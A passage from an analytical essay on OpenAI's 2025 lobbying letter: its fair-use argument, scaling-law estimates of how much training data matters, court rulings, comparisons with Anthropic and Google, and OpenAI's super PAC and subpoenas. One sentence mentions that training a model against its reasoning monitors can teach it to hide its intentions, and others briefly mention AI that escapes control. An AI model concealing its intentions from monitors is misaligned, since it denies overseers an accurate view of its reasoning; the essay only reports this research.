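The House committee also thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully trained on the outputs of American models. The Internet Governance Project quoted a TechCrunch reader who found it ironic that OpenAI called such copying a violation of its intellectual property while defending its own training on other people's work.

Lehane made that defence in the letter's copyright section. He argued that OpenAI's models learn patterns from works without reproducing them for the public, and so create something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". He criticised European rules that let rights holders opt out of AI training. He wrote that Chinese developers would have unfettered access to data regardless of the law, and that if American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

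His requests were milder than this prediction. He wanted the government to oppose restrictive copyright rules abroad, track how much data American developers could get, release more public data, and weigh in on lawsuits where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk. OpenAI had an interest in the last request because The New York Times and several groups of authors were suing it.

Mowshowitz called the fair-use position defensible but preferred mandatory licensing, like the system for music on the radio. A station can play a song without asking the songwriter, but it has to pay. An AI developer could similarly train on any published book and pay into a fund for authors. Someone would have to set the price and divide the money, which is difficult when a model draws on millions of works. But American developers would keep their access to the data, so Lehane's choice between free use and defeat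 leaves out a workable alternative.

### How much the data matters

Mowshowitz found the prediction itself absurd. "Everything is power laws", he wrote, meaning that a model's performance changes slowly as its training data grows or shrinks, so losing "some percentage" of the data could not decide the race. A formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla paper, shows what this means in numbers:

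L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, its average error when predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The researchers estimated A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

For 15 trillion tokens, the data term B/D^β is about 0.084. If copyright law removed a fifth of the tokens, the term would rise to 0.089, increasing the loss by about 0.005. According to the formula, a developer with a 70-billion-parameter model could offset this by using 85 billion parameters instead. If the law removed 90 per cent of the tokens, the loss would rise by about 0.08, and offsetting that would take a model more than a thousand times larger.

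These figures are only illustrative, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to training runs much smaller than those of current models. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the formula and obtained constants that roughly halve both increases. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that developers can repeat the same text up to four times with little loss, which would partly offset a large cut in training data. The formula also treats all tokens as equally useful, so it cannot measure the effect of losing medical journals while keeping forum posts.

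Mowshowitz's reply therefore works for the modest cut he described. But most text on the web is under copyright from the moment someone writes it, so American developers could lose far more than a fifth of their data if they had neither fair use nor licences. He also doubted that they would obey such restrictions, but even if he is right, that would not show that they could do without the data.

Models trained on restricted data give more direct evidence. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. They trailed Qwen3, a newer Chinese model of similar size trained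 on 36 trillion tokens. Open text can thus support a decent small model, but the experiment doesn't show whether there is enough of it for a frontier model.

Opt-outs of the kind Lehane criticised seem to handicap developers much less. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared small models trained with and without data from websites that block AI crawlers. The models trained without it had almost the same general knowledge, but did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. A Swiss public project later honoured such opt-outs and still had 15 trillion tokens on which to train Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model.

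Lehane's prediction would fit this evidence only if American companies lost most of their data and could not license it back. Chinese developers' access to data has not put them ahead, and CAISI estimates that they are eight months behind. But American companies were also training on copyrighted work in those years, so the gap does not show what would happen if they had to stop.

### Competition with authors, and the courts

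Mowshowitz quoted another objection, from Alexander Doria, the online name of Pierre-Carl Langlais, whose company Pleias trains models on open data. Doria argued that OpenAI's new products compete directly with the writers, journalists and Wikipedia editors whose work OpenAI trained them on. Courts had allowed Google to scan millions of books partly because a search tool showing short snippets did not replace the books. A model that writes articles and stories might replace some of the work it was trained on, which contradicts Lehane's claim about commercial value.

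American judges have disagreed about this argument. In February 2025, a month before OpenAI's letter, a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool that did not use generative AI. The first major rulings on generative models came that June, in two California cases. In one, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. He did not excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded and kept, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that claim.

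Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, but took a view close to Doria's. He wrote that AI training could flood the market with competing works, and that this would often make unlicensed training unlawful. The 13 authors suing Meta lost because they offered too little evidence of such harm. Neither ruling binds other judges, and authors with stronger evidence could win on Chhabria's reasoning.

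The government has been divided too. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that some commercial training goes beyond fair use, especially when the output competes with the original works. It considered compulsory licensing premature and preferred to let voluntary deals develop. Trump dismissed the office's head a day later. The July Action Plan did not address copyright, but at its launch Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book they learn from, and that China was not doing so. In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the White House said it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful but that the courts should decide. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively, an approach similar to the licensing system Mowshowitz preferred, but voluntary.

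## What the tone shows about OpenAI

Mowshowitz could accept the fair-use position and still object to how Lehane argued for it. Such objections led to his broadest conclusion about OpenAI. He reasoned that because the letter's language was extreme and people at OpenAI knew better, they must have chosen to sound that way. He thought this choice revealed the company's character, writing, "When people tell you who they are, you should believe them."

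### Vice signalling

Mowshowitz called the display vice signalling, a term already in academic use. People who signal virtue make moral statements so that others will think well of them. In *Vice Signaling* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò described speakers who instead purposely fall short of an audience's standards, typically those of only one part of it. A politician might say something cruel about refugees because his opponents' outrage proves his loyalty to his supporters. On this account, Lehane offended people like Mowshowitz to impress someone else. Mowshowitz suggested it was the current government and investors, writing that he could see why OpenAI would want to appeal to them.

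Mowshowitz said in March that he had noticed the same thing in earlier OpenAI documents. He drew the same inference in his January essay on the Economic Blueprint, though he did not use the phrase. He wrote that the blueprint made him physically ill, that the effect felt intentional, and that what the document revealed about its writers was perhaps the most important thing about it, even though he agreed with most of its requests.

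The letter partly supports the claim that OpenAI knew better. On its second page, Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Like the power laws Mowshowitz had cited, this implies that a modest cut in resources lowers a model's intelligence only slightly. Lehane added that OpenAI had learned to get more intelligence from computing power used while a model is answering, which requires no extra training data. Someone who believed both things would not expect the loss of some data to end the race. But Lehane also claimed that the economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially", so he may have thought that even a small lag would have a large economic cost.

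Mowshowitz's claim that OpenAI wanted people to notice the exaggeration is harder to support. Most lobbyists who exaggerate hope that officials will believe them. He argued that nobody would publish such a letter without wanting the hostile headlines that followed, but companies often misjudge their critics or don't care about them. His conclusion about OpenAI's character doesn't depend on this claim. If Lehane knowingly overstated a danger to win a legal privilege, that counts against OpenAI whether or not he meant Mowshowitz to notice.

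### Who speaks for OpenAI

Mowshowitz called OpenAI's lobbying, its public relations and many of Altman's public statements "consistently terrible and getting even worse", but he approved of some of the company's other work. He praised its statement of how it approaches alignment and its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave. He also liked its recent paper on what he calls the Most Forbidden Technique, which means training a model against the tools that monitor its reasoning. This can teach the model to hide its intentions from those tools. He thought OpenAI's decisions about releasing models were mostly fine, although he objected to its attempt to pretend that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model.

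This contrast makes it less clear whose character the letter revealed. *More on Various AI Action Plans* quotes an argument about the letter between Shakeel Hashim, editor of the newsletter Transformer, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon. Hashim could not see how Lehane's proposals fitted with OpenAI's recent warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Roon answered that the letter does mention biological weapons, and that OpenAI had to find out what the White House would be receptive to. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee, thought that people drawn to public relations tend to pursue influence without trying to hold consistent beliefs.

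If Ngo is right, the letter is poor evidence of what OpenAI's researchers believe but shows whom the company trusts to represent it in Washington. Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* describes signs of the same divide. A former employee told her that OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 had surprised longtime staff, some of whom signed an open letter supporting the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, had encouraged them to sign if they wanted to. The former employee thought the policy team had "gone too far off leash".

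### Pressman's defence

The best defence Mowshowitz found of the letter came from John Pressman, who writes about AI. He pointed out that the administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay there. He thought this White House practically demanded vice signalling from petitioners, so OpenAI had supplied it. He thought that, under the rhetoric, the letter gave broadly correct advice to tighten export controls on China, stop alienating allies and build more data centres. He had expected to give the submission zero or one out of five and thought it deserved about three. He was more troubled by Lehane's omissions, such as what to do about models that could give people recipes for mass destruction, or about superintelligent systems that escape control.

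Mowshowitz agreed about the omissions, but replied that several of the requests were self-interested overreaches and that vice signalling still counts when the audience wants it. He allowed that perhaps OpenAI had to do some of it, "but MY LORD NOT LIKE THAT". He called the letter a "strong, costly and credible" signal and believed that sending it would change the company.

That reply works as a moral judgement but is incomplete as an argument about evidence, because the letter reveals OpenAI's character only if a company merely adapting to its audience would have written something different. Suppose someone initially thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be unusually ruthless or an ordinary company adapting to its audience. If a ruthless company would write such a letter 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 60 per cent, the letter should raise their estimate of the probability that OpenAI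 is ruthless only from 50 to 60 per cent. If an ordinary company would write it just 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent.

OpenAI certainly adapted its tone. *Star-Spangled AI*, a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the January blueprint as a pivot after the 2024 election. Two years earlier, OpenAI had stressed the risks of frontier models and the need for government oversight, but now it argued against oversight by "borrowing the language of the right". A reader of Mowshowitz's January essay commented that the tone might simply be how one is supposed to talk to politicians. One way to check is to compare the tone of other companies' answers to the same White House request.

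### What Anthropic and Google wrote

Anthropic (2025) sent its submission on 6 March, a week before OpenAI. It also promised to strengthen America's "dominance", and warned that the world's leading AI might not represent American values if developers had to move abroad for electricity. But it wrote mostly of "adversaries" and gave more specific warnings about its own technology. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting aspects of biological weapons development. It wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was not yet dangerous in that way but had answered most questions about biological weapons even when the person asking was plainly malicious.

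Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to learn to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or American. It thought developers, including itself, should have to run such tests if the evidence showed critical risks to national security. OpenAI had proposed only voluntary testing. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* still found nothing particularly stringent in Anthropic's safety requests.

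Anthropic wanted stricter chip export controls than OpenAI did. It wanted to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and to lower the number of advanced chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without a review. OpenAI used fiercer language about the Chinese Communist Party but asked for looser controls on sales to third countries. Each company's position suited its own interests, since OpenAI hoped to sell more widely abroad and Anthropic would gain if Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

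Google (2025) submitted its response on the same day as OpenAI, and welcomed the administration's aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its requests overlapped heavily with OpenAI's. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and copyright rules that let it train on published work. According to Just Security's comparison of the submissions, Google also argued that businesses deploying a model should be liable when someone misuses their applications. It proposed working with the government on standards for threats to national security.

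Mowshowitz ranked the three companies' proposals. He disliked how far Anthropic had pushed existential risk aside, but called its proposals a "least you can do" agenda with many thoughtful details. He has said that he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid bias. He was modestly disappointed by Google's response, which he called "mostly Ordinary Decent Corporate Lobbying". He thought its preemption request amounted to a total free pass and its position on misuse went much too far. But he credited Google for not threatening that America would lose to China unless the company got its way on copyright.

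Google's response is the most useful for judging OpenAI's, because Google was also writing to the White House and wanted many of the same things. Google did not predict national defeat, so the White House evidently did not require such a prediction. But Just Security found concern about Chinese progress in nearly every submission it reviewed, so only the extremity of OpenAI's version needs explaining. Two other companies are also a small sample for judging what an ordinary company would write.

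The comparison also weakens Mowshowitz's inference because Google and OpenAI asked for similar relief from state law in very different tones, so tone was a poor guide to what each company wanted. Mowshowitz himself gave tone less weight when he judged the government's Action Plan that July. He later conceded in a comment that he should have stressed more how terrible he found its rhetoric and the administration's overall direction. He had some reason to treat the two documents differently, since people can judge a government by what its agencies do next, while a petitioner's letter is mostly words. For the same reason, OpenAI's actions after March 2025 are better evidence than the tone of its letter.

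### The super PAC

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lapowsky reports that it started with $100 million and raised $125 million by the end of the year. Lehane had input into its creation, and its founders modelled it on Fairshake, the super PAC he had helped set up for the cryptocurrency industry. They wanted to fight the patchwork of state AI laws and keep the politicians promoting them out of office.

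The first target of the super PAC Leading the Future was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements hardly mentioned AI safety and instead accused Bores of enabling deportations through his former job at the software company Palantir, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the super PAC's donors. Bores says he left Palantir because of its contract with the immigration authorities. He thought Leading the Future had announced its campaign against him more than a year before the election to scare other legislators away from regulating AI.

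OpenAI kept a formal distance. It referred Lapowsky's questions to the super PAC, which did not reply. The Information had reported that Lehane gives the group "informal advice". When Lapowsky raised a different donation, $25 million from Brockman to President Trump's super PAC, OpenAI emphasised that he had made it in a personal capacity. These distinctions matter for establishing what the company itself paid for, but they matter less for judging its leadership, because the people involved were its president and its chief lobbyist. In *OpenAI #14* (2025), Mowshowitz said that Brockman's money alone would have been "one thing", but that Lehane's role took it far beyond that. He went too far in saying that the group opposed any state regulation of AI for any reason, since its public complaint was about differing state rules.

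Pressman's defence does not cover this, because a company that only wanted to please whoever held office would have little reason to help design a campaign against particular legislators.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI also investigated its critics without being asked to by the White House. In 2025 it was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder turned rival who opposed its plan to become a for-profit company. Encode, a small nonprofit that was also campaigning for California's SB 53, filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI then served subpoenas on Encode and several other nonprofits that had objected to the restructuring. A sheriff's deputy brought one to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel.

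OpenAI wanted documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin answered that no such documents existed. According to Lapowsky, the demand included communications with Musk about SB 53, and Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate the bill's supporters. Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation", and OpenAI said its legal team, not Lehane, handled such requests.

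OpenAI had little basis for suspecting that Encode had ties to Musk. Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk once funded. (The institute has also funded the publisher of Lapowsky's article.) Mowshowitz thought the theory made no sense because Encode had recently filed a complaint against Musk's AI company. He wondered whether OpenAI's leaders believed it or were only saying what might work, and hoped they were lying, because "it beats the alternatives".

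The subpoenas fit Mowshowitz's picture of an aggressive company better than Pressman's picture of a polite guest. Still, a lawsuit gives a company reasons unrelated to lobbying to demand documents, and others at OpenAI disagreed with the tactic, including Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, who criticised the subpoenas publicly.

### How Mowshowitz's verdict changed

In *OpenAI #14*, Mowshowitz described the March letter as part of a longer lobbying history, alongside reports that OpenAI had helped weaken the European Union's AI Act. He found the super PAC, the letter to Newsom and the subpoenas "substantially worse than I was expecting", and added that this was presumably his mistake. His surprise is odd, given his advice in March to believe what OpenAI had shown about itself. Either he had not fully taken that advice, or the letter's tone was less useful for predicting the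 company's actions than he thought.

By October 2025 Mowshowitz was blaming particular people more. After Calvin published part of the subpoena, Mowshowitz wrote that sending a subpoena could be routine but the breadth of this one was not. He said a prompt apology from Altman would by itself roughly halve his concern about the incident, and firing Lehane would substantially improve his opinion of OpenAI.

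In April 2026, Mowshowitz set a more demanding condition for believing OpenAI. The company had just published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, whose proposals included a public wealth fund, audits and plans for containing dangerous models. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), Mowshowitz called the document a PR stunt. He would believe OpenAI meant it if the company spent large amounts of "political and actual capital" on such changes instead of on Leading the Future, and risked antagonising people like David Sacks, the administration's leading advocate of light regulation. Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the proposals, thought the scepticism reasonable and accepted that "at this stage these are just words".

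Two months later Mowshowitz read OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI and called it "highly reasonable" and well above his expectations. He welcomed its discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, but thought OpenAI was still not fully candid about it. He worried that Congress would weaken state laws that were already weak, preempt too much and then never act again. He also doubted that fines of a million dollars, or even a billion, could force a company to comply. But if OpenAI and the super PACs it supports really adopted the blueprint as their position, and the underhanded tactics stopped, he would "be fine with that".

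### Two explanations of the reversal

OpenAI has since met part of the April condition. It spent political capital by backing the Illinois audit law against much of its industry, and in September it called for binding national rules. But Mowshowitz had also asked for the money to stop flowing to Leading the Future, and Brockman was still helping to fund it in September. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that super PACs backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily for a national framework that would override state rules. OpenAI's blueprint would also override some state rules, so the two campaigns overlap.

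Stan argues that "who holds the pen" explains OpenAI's seemingly contradictory positions. On this view, the company will accept state or federal regulation that it helps write. The Illinois law is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic supported that bill before OpenAI did.

OpenAI says it changed because AI capabilities jumped. Critics suspect it was again adapting to a new audience, and Lehane's admission that he had been saving proposals for a more Democratic Washington gives them some support. The timing fits both explanations, because more capable models also alarmed voters and politicians and so helped create the new audience.

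OpenAI's earlier history is more informative. In May 2023, Altman proposed to a Senate committee that the government license companies developing large language models, and Lapowsky notes that he has since backed away from this. Models improved greatly over the next two years, yet by March 2025 OpenAI was asking for a voluntary partnership and protection from state law. If rising capabilities were enough to make the company want binding rules, its support for them should have grown.
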